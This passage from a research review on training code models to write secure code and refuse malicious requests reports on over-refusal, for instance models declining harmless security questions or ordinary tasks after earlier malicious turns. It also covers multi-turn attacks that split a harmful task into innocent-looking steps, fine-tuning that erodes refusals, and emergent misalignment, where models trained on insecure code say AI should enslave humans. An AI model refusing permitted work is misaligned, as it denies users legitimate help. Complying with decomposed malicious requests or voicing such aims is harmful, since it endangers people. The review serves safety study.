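GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, which changes the effect over the course of training. Two groups of eight answers illustrate this:

| Group | Advantage of secure code | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of vulnerable code |
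|---|---|---|---|
| 4 secure, 2 refusals, 2 vulnerable | +0.73 | +0.24 | −1.70 |
| 6 secure, 2 refusals | +0.58 | −1.73 | none in group |

Training reinforces a refusal whenever the group's average reward is below 0.8. Refusals should therefore become more common early on, when many answers are vulnerable, and rarer once the model usually writes secure code. If the model never learns to do a task securely, it should end up refusing that task. These are predictions from the formula, not measurements, but they are a reason to check over-refusal separately for each weakness type.

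For malicious requests, an answer receives the full reward if it is in the right format and gives no harmful help, so a flat refusal receives the same reward as a useful partial answer. The policy's instruction to help with the safe part of a request shapes the examples in rule learning, but reinforcement learning gives no extra reward for following it.

### What each stage changed

The PurpCode team trained a 14B and a 32B version of Qwen2.5 and tested both after each stage. All scores are percentages, and higher is better:

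| Test | 14B original | 14B after rules | 14B final | 32B original | 32B after rules | 32B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure code | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| CodeLMSec, secure code | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval (Python), joint score | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Malicious requests, safe response | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
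| Harmless security requests, answered | 90.1 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |
| XSCode, answered with secure code | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| HumanEval+, pass@1 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+, pass@1 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.1 |

The large security gains were measured with static analysis. On CWEval, which also checks whether the code works, the 14B model gained one task and the 32B model gained two. These counts assume 25 Python tasks, as implied by scores that move in steps of four points.

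Training could do little to improve how the models responded to plainly malicious requests, because the original models already handled at least 98% of them safely when given a system prompt that set out the safety policy. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99.6% and 99.7%. PurpCode's contribution here was mainly to make the models' code more secure without losing these refusals.

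The 14B model's unsafe responses rose from about 9 to 38 in 1,000. The PurpCode team attributes the increase to randomness. The increase is too large to come from chance variation among the requests, but it could come from variation between training runs. A second run, which picked informative requests for each update differently, gave safe responses 99.2% of the time. It also answered fewer harmless security requests, 93.5% compared with 97.9% in the first run.

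After rule learning, the 32B model answered only 62.5% of harmless security requests appropriately, down from 84.4%. After reinforcement learning, it reached 92.7%, close to o4-mini's 92.5% and below Claude Sonnet 4's 96.1%. It probably recovered because it now lost its reward for refusing ordinary coding tasks and security questions. However, nobody trained a version without those requests, so their contribution is unknown. The 14B model had no such drop after rule learning.

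### How over-refusal shows up in the scores

A high security score can hide over-refusal. In PurpCode's tests, 97.9% of the CodeLMSec results from the 14B model trained with SafeCoder were secure, but the model gave appropriate answers to only 26.3% of harmless security requests. PurpCode concludes that SafeCoder's security depends largely on over-refusal. Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the model's general abilities, since the judge also counted irrelevant answers as failures and the model's HumanEval+ score had dropped from 79.9% to 48.8%. Reporting refusals and irrelevant answers separately would show which explanation is right.

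The harmless security requests in the table are the 750 prompts behind CyberSecEval's False Refusal Rate. They are wordy and reveal little about how a model handles everyday programming. The PurpCode team built XSCode to test this. It contains 589 requests of one or two sentences for standard software features, each using a technical term associated with some weakness. A request might be for a sales report that runs a raw query. Every request has a secure solution. Language models generated thousands of candidates, and six graduate students spent a total of 24 hours choosing from them.

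XSCode counts a success only if the model answers and CodeGuru finds no vulnerability in the code. The 14B model's rise from 83.9% to 97.3% could therefore reflect fewer refusals, fewer vulnerabilities or both. Anyone using XSCode to measure over-refusal should also report how many requests the model declined.

### Malicious requests split across a conversation

A user who expects a refusal can break a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to delete all of another user's files. The attacker first requests code to list the folders, and later code to delete a folder and everything in it.

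PurpCode-32B resisted 99.8% of malicious requests made directly, but only 87.8% of those that an automated attacker spread over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1% of the multi-turn attacks and Qwen3-32B resisted 70.1%. The PurpCode team suggests that PurpCode-32B did worse on multi-turn attacks than on direct requests because its reinforcement learning used only single requests.

PurpCode-32B sometimes declines when a conversation turns from an ordinary request to a malicious one. In one published conversation, it wrote Python code to check whether a firmware update was compatible with a device. The user then asked it to turn the material into a guide to exploiting unpatched devices. It declined and described how to secure firmware updates instead, while the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the guide.

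MoCHA supplies training data for this problem. It has 10,084 training examples covering twelve kinds of malicious software, in single requests and in conversations. Zhou and colleagues kept a thirteenth kind, logic bombs, for testing. A logic bomb is harmful code that stays dormant until some event triggers it. They fine-tuned nine models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve programming ability. Seven of the models were code-specialised and two were general Llama models. Their average refusal rates were:

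| Models | Familiar kinds, before | Familiar kinds, after | Logic bombs, before | Logic bombs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven code-specialised | 27.9% | 55.4% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| Two general | 26.3% | 54.3% | 17.0% | 42.5% |

A safety instruction in the system prompt raised the average across all nine models and both test sets from 22% to only 26%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning.

If the misaligned-bias hypothesis were correct, refusals should have generalised poorly to logic bombs, especially in the code-specialised models. But the code-specialised and general models improved by similar amounts. This fits the rival explanation that the refusal examples had a gap, although the comparison included only two general models.

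Refusals also increased on four test sets from other teams, including RMCBench. The headline improvement of "up to 32.4%" is the average gain on one of them, MaliciousGPT, but the scores listed for the nine models give an average gain of 25.2 percentage points there, with individual gains from 0 to 62.2. The models' average scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ changed by between −3.9 and +3.3 points.

Those coding scores don't rule out over-refusal, because ordinary programming puzzles don't look dangerous. Zhou and colleagues report no test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the models may partly have learned to refuse more security-related requests of every kind. The published conversations are more encouraging. In one, the trained model helps with harmless early steps, such as writing a program to list and copy documents, and refuses once the malicious purpose becomes explicit.

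### AlquistCoder's separate intent classifier

In *AlquistCoder*, Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) pursue both targets with a model small enough to run locally. They train Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. To create the training data, they write structured lists of weakness types, programming domains and patterns of malicious intent. Language models combine entries from the lists into requests and answers, and further checks remove poor ones. The project's public collection, CIIRC-NLP's *AlquistCoder-1*, has about 140,000 fine-tuning examples and 6,690 preference examples.

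CIIRC, the Czech institute that built AlquistCoder, reports in its *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025) that 15.1% of the model's answers were vulnerable on VulnBench, a set of difficult Python requests that the team created, compared with 49.7% for Phi-4-mini. AlquistCoder's HumanEval pass@1 was 77.4%, compared with Phi-4-mini's 74.4%.

Refusal was much less successful. On MalBench, the team's test of manipulation over several turns, the model gave malicious help in 65.5% of cases. Adding a separate classifier that estimates intent from the user's messages cut this to 13.4%. On CyberSecEval's requests for help with attacks, the classifier reduced the rate from 39.4% to 12.2%. PurpCode's rates on those requests are far lower, but the figures may not be comparable. Its team had replaced the benchmark's judge because the judge often counted harmless explanations as malicious help.

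A classifier is easy to update without retraining the coding model, but it adds refusals. In the earlier 8B system, Kobza and colleagues measured false refusals on CyberSecEval with and without the guardrails, which included a classifier of this kind. The model alone refused 3.9% of harmless requests, and the full system refused 12.0%. The card for the 3.8B model gives no false-refusal rate, so it is unclear whether its lower MalBench score came with more refusals of harmless requests.

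The earlier classifier also shows why one filter can't serve both targets. It blocked 95% of openly malicious requests from an automated attacker but only 14.5% of the prompts that the competition's red teams sent. Most of the red teams' prompts asked for ordinary programs that are easy to write insecurely. The classifier was usually right to let them through, and the coding model then had to answer them safely.

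### Training examples that reduce over-refusal

Mixing ordinary programming tasks into the training data protects a model's coding ability, but it doesn't teach the model where to stop refusing. To learn that, the model needs harmless examples that resemble the requests it should decline.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from the 8B AlquistCoder. Kobza and colleagues tested it on conversations in which a harmless request followed mostly malicious ones. The model they were given never refused the harmless request. The system refused it 26.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 36.5% after a first round of DPO, while its secure-coding score rose from 42.8% to 90.0%. The next version refused it 1.7% of the time and wrote slightly more secure code.

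Kobza and colleagues wrote preference pairs to correct this fault. In each pair, the rejected answer declines a harmless request because of an earlier malicious one, and the preferred answer helps. They don't say outright that these pairs caused the improvement, but the pairs target exactly the behaviour that changed. The fine-tuning data already contained conversations that mixed harmless and harmful requests, so good examples alone had not been enough. The model may have needed to see the unwanted refusal marked as the worse answer.

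Some of their other pairs probably encourage over-refusal. To counter red teams that asked the model to translate vulnerable code into Python, they made the preferred answer a refusal saying that the assistant handles only Python. This suited a Python-only competition, but elsewhere a programmer moving an old system to Python would make the same request, and a secure translation would be the better preferred answer. When the user supplied vulnerable Python code and asked for a change, the preferred answer made the change and fixed the flaw.

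The wording of refusals may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separated typical refusals into a stock sentence and the reasons for declining. Models trained only on the reasons wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. This is plausibly because models easily learn to associate alarming words with a sentence repeated across thousands of examples, whereas reasons differ between requests.

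Kim and Kim studied general models, but the two styles already exist in code training. A MoCHA-trained model declined the request for the file-copying script with a single stock sentence, while PurpCode's models write an analysis of the request before they answer. Training two copies of a model on the same malicious requests, one in each style, and testing both on CyberSecEval's harmless requests would show whether the effect holds for code.

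## Making the training hold across languages, weaknesses and wordings

A model that has learned to escape text in Python web pages may not do the same in JavaScript, or even in Python once the comments in the file change. A difference between a model's training inputs and those it receives later is called a distribution shift. Most test sets mix several shifts, so a developer can't easily tell from a low score which training examples to add.

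### Testing one change at a time

Each row of this table changes one thing and keeps the rest as constant as possible:

| What changes | Held-out test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | New programs with a weakness type from the training data | Code is secure only where the task resembles a training example |
| Weakness type | Tasks with weakness types missing from the training data | The gain disappears, or flaws become more common |
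| Programming language | The same tasks in a language left out of training | The model omits a protection it uses in the training languages |
| Wording | The same tasks with rephrased or missing comments | Code becomes insecure although the task is the same |
| Prose or code as input | The same malicious purpose, described in words or shown as a program | The model refuses the description but extends the program |
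| Task size | The same feature as a single function and as part of a large project | The function is secure alone but not in the project |

Held-out tasks may simply be harder, so the trained model's score on them isn't enough. A developer also needs the untrained model's score on the same tasks, and both scores on familiar tasks:

transfer gap = (familiar after − familiar before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

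Suppose training raises the joint score from 40% to 60% on familiar tasks and from 30% to 35% on held-out ones. The gap between the two gains is 20 − 5 = 15 points, and it would be zero if the whole gain had carried over to the held-out tasks.

### New code with a familiar weakness

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues made this comparison for new code in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026). They started with ten unfinished programs, each designed around one weakness type, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. For each language, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on 54 secure examples. They also tried three kinds of prompt. To score the answers, they checked for weaknesses with CodeQL, plus a script for Go, and added up the severity scores.

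Averaged over the four models and four languages, total severity fell by:

- 22% when the prompt showed insecure code to avoid;
- 43% when it contained a security checklist;
- 59% when the model first wrote its own security prompt;
- 80% after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning examples were secure solutions to the same ten programs used for testing, so the 80% may partly reflect memorised answers. To check, the researchers wrote three new programs with weakness types from the original set. The results varied widely. GPT-4.1's severity reduction in Python was 83% on the new programs and 74% on the originals, while DeepSeek R1's in Java was 61% on the new programs and 79% on the originals. Some of the benefit carries over to new programs, but three are too few to estimate how much.

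In about 11% of the combinations of program and language, fine-tuning also introduced types of weakness that the original answers lacked. Across the four techniques, models sometimes checked user input with search patterns so inefficient that an attacker could use them to tie up the server. Testing only for the intended weakness would miss these flaws.

### Weakness types left out of training

The simplest way to hold out a weakness type is to remove every training example with its CWE number. Wang, Peng and colleagues did this when they tested SecureVibe, which improved on both of their benchmarks, although seven of the 78 project tasks also involved a weakness included in training. Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on 12 tasks covering four types excluded from training.

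Two CWE numbers can describe nearly the same mistake. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on nine weakness types and tested on 17 others. They checked that the two groups shared no CodeQL rules and that prompts were less similar between groups than within them. But the test group included CWE-119, the general category for out-of-bounds memory access, and the training group included two specific forms of it, CWE-125 and CWE-787.

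The held-out weakness types also need to be new to every method in the comparison. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) reports that SafeCoder beat the paper's own method by 19.3 to 29.6 points on unseen weaknesses in two StarCoder2 models. SafeCoder probably did better because its training data included those weaknesses.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues studied model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. An editing method called DINM raised the average share of code without CodeQL alarms from 70.6% to 78.1% on familiar weaknesses. The gain on unseen weaknesses was slightly less than half as large, from 55.0% to 58.5%.

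Another method, UltraEdit, had the same average gain of 3.5 points on unseen weaknesses, but all of it came from two of the six models, and both had become much worse at programming. At the lowest sampling temperature, which makes answers least random, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's HumanEval pass@1 fell from 46.7% to 31.1%, and CodeGen-6B's fell from 18.6% to 10.4%. The other four models kept their coding ability, and their security scores on unseen weaknesses changed by between −1.1 and +0.1 points. UltraEdit's apparent transfer may therefore come from broken code that the security tests don't flag. Security tests on unseen weaknesses need to be paired with functional tests, just as tests on familiar weaknesses do.

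### Tree-like self-play

In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer by training models on the points where programs go wrong. In their method, tree-like self-play, a language model reads a secure function and marks the lines where a programmer could easily have introduced a flaw. For example, it might mark a line that copies text with `strncpy`, which limits the length, because a careless programmer would use `strcpy`, which doesn't.

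The model in training receives a secure function up to a marked line and writes its own continuation. The DPO loss then trains it to prefer the original function to its own version. The reference model is the model from the previous round, which also wrote the rejected version. The two programs are identical up to the marked line, so only the continuations affect the loss. The newly trained model then writes the continuations for the next round.

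The procedure doesn't check whether a continuation is insecure, so if the model writes a secure alternative, training still makes that alternative less likely. This should happen more often as the model improves.

For the unseen-weakness test, the team trained on C and C++ functions covering 110 CWE types and tested on 40 types. A language model judged the answers and counted the vulnerabilities:

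| Model | Untrained | Plain fine-tuning | Ordinary self-play | Tree-like self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities in Code Llama but greatly increased them in both Qwen models. Tree-like self-play produced the fewest vulnerabilities in all three models. In their discussion, Chen, Zhang and colleagues give its result for Code Llama as 27, but that is the number of affected files, and the number of vulnerabilities is 34. Their headline reduction of 24.5% is close to the average across the three models, but the reduction was 47% for Code Llama and only 13% and 14% for the Qwen models.

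The increase for plain fine-tuning may have come from the Qwen models writing more complete programs, which gave the judge more code in which to find flaws, rather than from a loss of ability to write secure code. Fine-tuning also raised the 7B model's HumanEval score from 51.6% to 73.3%, while tree-like self-play raised it only to 55.0%. The team didn't test whether the C and C++ answers worked, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

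The paper is also unclear about how new the 40 types were. It describes them in one place as absent from the training data, and in another as the full list in CodeQL's standard benchmark, which could overlap with the 110 training types.

The method appears to help with only some weaknesses. Compared with ordinary self-play, it reduced unchecked return values from 12 to 0 and buffer overflows from 32 to 20. But cases where a program used memory it had already released rose from 3 to 7, and null-pointer errors from 7 to 14. An unchecked return value is a mistake on one line, whereas the release of memory and its later use can be far apart, and marking a single line doesn't teach the model to connect them.

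### From C and C++ to other languages

Testing whether training transfers between languages requires equivalent tasks in each language, but some weaknesses have no close equivalent. For example, ordinary Python code rarely has the memory errors common in C. Web and file-handling tasks are easier to translate if the tester uses a comparable framework in each language.

*Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced Stream of Revision, which trains a model to correct code while still writing it. The model can produce a special token that starts a revision, copy the flawed passage and write a replacement. A separate program inserts the replacement before the user sees the code. The model can copy only text that occurs earlier in the code. Without this restriction, the model tried in 36 of 355 cases to revise code that didn't exist.

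The team trained on about 1,000 fixes to real C and C++ functions, along with ordinary coding instructions. They then measured the share of answers that passed the static checks in CyberSecEval 2, before and after training:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (in training) | 64.4% → 73.8% | 62.4% → 75.3% | 70.4% → 77.2% |
| C++ (in training) | 76.0% → 83.5% | 76.5% → 84.3% | 78.9% → 86.4% |
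| C# | 72.5% → 79.8% | 78.0% → 73.9% | 75.5% → 77.5% |
| Java | 61.6% → 70.1% | 62.8% → 69.5% | 76.1% → 72.7% |
| JavaScript | 59.8% → 65.2% | 61.8% → 68.4% | 70.8% → 69.4% |
| Python | 75.2% → 81.6% | 71.5% → 83.7% | 83.9% → 85.1% |

The average transfer gap is 1.5 points for the larger Qwen model, 5.0 for the smaller one and 7.5 for Code Llama, whose gain disappeared in the new languages. The method and the security examples were the same, so transfer depends heavily on the model. The larger Qwen model's results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the training teaches security patterns that apply in any language, but Code Llama's do not. These scores don't show whether the programs worked.

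Training on a language doesn't guarantee a better score in it either. In the same tests, ProSec lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 78.0% to 67.7% in C# and from 62.8% to 55.0% in Java, although its training had covered both languages.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that tree-like self-play transferred from C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. However, their Code Llama counts for this test match those for a C and C++ test, so one set may be a copying error. SecPI is better evidence, because Wang, Mündler and colleagues trained only on Python and found higher joint scores in other languages for all four models.

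### Rewording the comments

Tessa and colleagues tested whether SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec depend on wording by changing the comments in their prompts. PromSec improves the prompt instead of training the code model. It has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, repairs the flaws an analyser finds, turns the repaired program into a better prompt and repeats the process.

Reversing the security advice in the comments lowered SVEN's security rate by 13.1 points and SafeCoder's by 8.4 on the tests their developers had used, more than informal wording did. Informal wording is the fairer test of whether the training holds across wordings, because reversed advice changes what the user seems to want.

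The team then used CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. These figures are shares of all expected answers, including those that a method failed to produce:

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL judges it secure | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Doesn't work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passes, with informal comments | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
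| Passes, with reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |

Before any rewording, CodeQL's figures were already 7 to 22 times the share that passed the unit tests. Tessa and colleagues describe the 37% to 60% as the part of the "secure" output that doesn't work, but these are percentages of all expected answers.

The paper's headline claim is that joint scores collapse to between 3% and 17% after rewording. An answer counts toward these scores only if it passes the unit tests and satisfies CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. Under the same rule, the scores were already only 7.0% to 15.5% before rewording, and reversed advice slightly raised two of the three scores.

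These scores also contain an error. SafeCoder scores 10.2% under the combined rule but 3.0% on the unit tests alone, and adding requirements can't make more answers pass. The unit-test results in the table are more believable, and they fell in every case.

SafeCoder's results fell partly because more answers were missing. It produced code for 73.4% of the expected answers with the original comments and only 45.7% with informal ones. Among the answers it did produce, the share passing the tests fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The audit didn't run the untrained models on CodeSecEval, so it can't show whether rewording undid the training or made the tasks harder for old, small models.

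SVEN's two prefixes provide clearer evidence that the training depends on wording. With reversed advice, the secure prefix's security rate fell from 93.7% to 80.6%, while the insecure prefix's rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 58.5 points to 34.3, so both prefixes lost some influence. If the new comments had only made the model write worse code, both rates should have fallen.

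The model-editing study found that rewording a prompt did little harm. DINM's average security rate across the reworded versions was 95.2%. But all the versions came from one SQL-injection task, and the models already averaged 88.6% on them before editing.

### Prose, code and larger tasks

There is much less evidence on whether refusals learned from prose carry over to code. RMCBench and RedCode report conflicting results on whether models refuse prose or code requests more readily, and both tested already trained models without controlling how they had learned to refuse. PurpCode, MoCHA and AlquistCoder include coding requests in their refusal training, so their results don't show whether training on prose alone would have been enough.

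A developer could directly test whether refusals learned from prose descriptions carry over to existing code by training two copies of a model to refuse the same malicious purposes. One copy would see only prose descriptions, while the other would see half of the purposes as existing programs to extend. The developer would then test both copies on new purposes in each form. If the prose-trained copy refused the descriptions but extended the matching programs, its training would not have carried over.

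The test also needs harmless programs that resemble the malicious ones. Otherwise, a model that refused to work on any suspicious-looking code would appear to succeed.

Few studies have directly tested the effect of task size, either. Stream of Revision's training functions average about 1,000 tokens and SafeCoder's mined programs are even shorter, whereas SusVibes uses whole projects. SecureVibe's results differed between existing projects and new web applications, but those tasks also differ in ways other than size.

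A cleaner comparison would test the same feature in tasks of different sizes. For example, a tester could ask for Django's password check as a separate function, with all the necessary facts in the prompt, and then ask an agent to add it to the full project. If only the project version is insecure, the tester can use the record of which files the agent opened to see whether it missed the relevant code or read it and still overlooked the risk.

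### Choosing training examples to fix a failure

A gain may fail to carry over because the training data are too narrow. If so, the model hasn't learned the right protection, and the remedy is to add examples of the missing weakness or language. SafeCoder's large lead on weaknesses that were probably in its training data supports this explanation. But adding more examples of the same kind may do little. When Yang and colleagues expanded their training set from 923 examples to more than 8,000 by including less focused fixes, security in C and C++ didn't improve significantly, and the model made more unnecessary revisions.

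Another possibility, which the SVEN results support, is that the model has tied the secure pattern to surface cues, such as how comments are phrased. If so, the training mix should pair each secure program with several differently worded requests, including informal ones and ones with few comments. It should also include harmless tasks with the same wording, so that the model doesn't learn to apply a protection whenever a particular word appears.

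The model may also know the protection but fail to use it. SecPI's gains in other languages after training on Python exercises fit this explanation, as does a comparison in the Stream of Revision study. Training the larger Qwen model on the corrected functions alone raised its security score in C by about two points, while training it on the same fixes written as revisions raised the score by more than nine. This suggests that examples should show the model finding and correcting a flaw, as well as the finished code. Yang and colleagues didn't report scores in the other languages for the model trained only on corrected functions, so it isn't known whether training on revisions also improves transfer.

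These explanations can all apply to the same model, but a developer can separate them by repeating each failed task in two ways:

- With the original wording restored, a secure answer points to surface cues.
- With a detailed description of the attack added, a secure answer suggests that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it.
- If neither change helps, the model probably needs new examples.

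The description must be detailed, because naming the weakness alone did little to help agents on SusVibes. For flaws that develop over many lines, such as the use of released memory, new examples should show the whole path from the release to the later use. The developer must also keep some weaknesses, languages and wordings out of the training mix to measure whether the training transfers to them.

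## Keeping the training intact through later fine-tuning

A company that adopts a safe coding model often trains it further on its own code, on mathematics or on examples of the style it wants. This data usually contains nothing harmful, but training on it can still undo much of the earlier safety training.

### Lost refusals after harmless training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small general models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on samples from Alpaca and Dolly. These are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The researchers then sent the models harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had GPT-4o mini judge the replies. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that received an unsafe answer:

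| Later training | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 Dolly examples, all weights | 66.9% | 73.6% |
| 5,000 Alpaca examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

More refusal training beforehand gave little protection. After training on about 10,000 refusals, both models started at 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rates to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

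Training all the weights with these settings cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%. Some of Llama's lost refusals may reflect this general damage. Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples while its attack success rate rose by 56 points, so general damage explains little of that rise. LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, largely preserved both knowledge and refusals after 100 examples, but Llama's refusals had weakened considerably after 5,000.

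Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that LoRA didn't prevent the loss of safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on about 14,600 examples from each of the same two collections, and both models complied with more harmful requests every time. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. New content therefore seems to do more damage than fine-tuning itself, which is another reason to train a model on its own outputs, as ProSec does.

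Neither study fine-tuned models on code. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, a conventional 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety training had an attack success rate of 38.8%, nearly four times its earlier rate.

There is less evidence from training on harmless code. The closest measurement is PurpCode's finding that a model gave fewer safe responses to malicious requests after ProSec, but this covers only one model and one method of preference training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that even training on secure code made models' answers to unrelated prompts somewhat worse, though it didn't measure refusals.

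These results also bear on the misaligned-bias hypothesis, which predicts that refusals will wear off when developers train a model on more code. Refusals also wear off after training on ordinary prose, so losing them after code training is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A useful test would be to train one copy of a model on harmless code and another on the same amount of harmless prose, then compare how much each copy's refusals wear off.

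### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

Training on insecure code can cause a different problem, called emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on subjects unrelated to code. The team that discovered it released its first results in February 2025 and published the latest version in Nature as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

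The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests were ordinary and never mentioned security, and every answer was vulnerable code without a warning. In one example, the request is for a function that copies a file. The code copies it but also lets every user on the computer change the copy.

After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and removed incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

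Betley and colleagues compared this model with three controls:

- a model trained on secure answers to the same requests;
- a model trained on the same insecure answers, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching;
- a "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests.

None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The teaching examples contained the same vulnerable code, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent, which in the original data is to give flawed code to someone who doesn't expect it.

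The model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the jailbroken model complied with them. A refusal test can therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. For their own study, Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had models complete them. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, then compared each with a copy trained on secure code.

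GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse in both training runs than their copies trained on secure code. Three others were worse in one of the two runs. Most code-specialised models in secure-code research are far smaller, which suggests they are at lower risk.

Smaller models still carry some risk. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, at a rate below 10%. Requiring answers as Python strings raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Users of a coding model often make requests that look like its training data, so testing with plain questions may understate the problem.

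### Whether insecure code erodes earlier alignment

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that training on insecure code removes earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. The study compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model trained on insecure code. The instruction-tuned model gave a low probability to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people, while the other two gave it much higher probabilities that were very similar to each other.

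Giordani also measured gradients, the directions in which each training example would change the weights. Insecure examples and teaching examples often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions, even though their answers were identical. This supports the idea that the model responds to apparent intent as well as the code.

Erosion would also mean that better-aligned models lose more alignment during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found this pattern, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after they accounted for model size. But a model with a high initial score can drop further, and they acknowledge that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

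Fine-tuning on insecure code probably teaches a model some bad behaviour as well as weakening its earlier alignment training. The main evidence that weakening isn't the only cause comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no alignment training to lose. Betley and colleagues trained copies of it on secure and insecure code, and the copies trained on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers. Because these models answered every question with code, the team had to place the questions inside a web application, which made it hard to tell misaligned answers from ordinary insecure code. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the loss of earlier training alone wouldn't produce such a large difference.

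### Examples to imitate and examples to reject

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the model learns to reproduce insecure code. SafeCoder, ProSec and LPO also train on insecure code, but their losses make the model less likely to generate it. The experiments therefore give no direct reason to avoid using insecure programs as rejected examples.

No published study appears to test the difference directly. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares fine-tuning with preference methods, including DPO, as ways to misalign a model, but its misalignment data treats unsafe answers as preferred and refusals as rejected. A direct test could train four copies of a model on the same pairs of secure and insecure code. One copy would imitate the secure code, one would imitate the insecure code, and the other two would learn with DPO to prefer one or the other. The tester would then ask all four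 the same questions about subjects other than code.

A model can also learn to imitate insecure code that was mislabelled as secure, as some programs in DiSCo were. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, which would make such mistakes seem harmless.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give a reason for more caution in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt required the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment of this kind.

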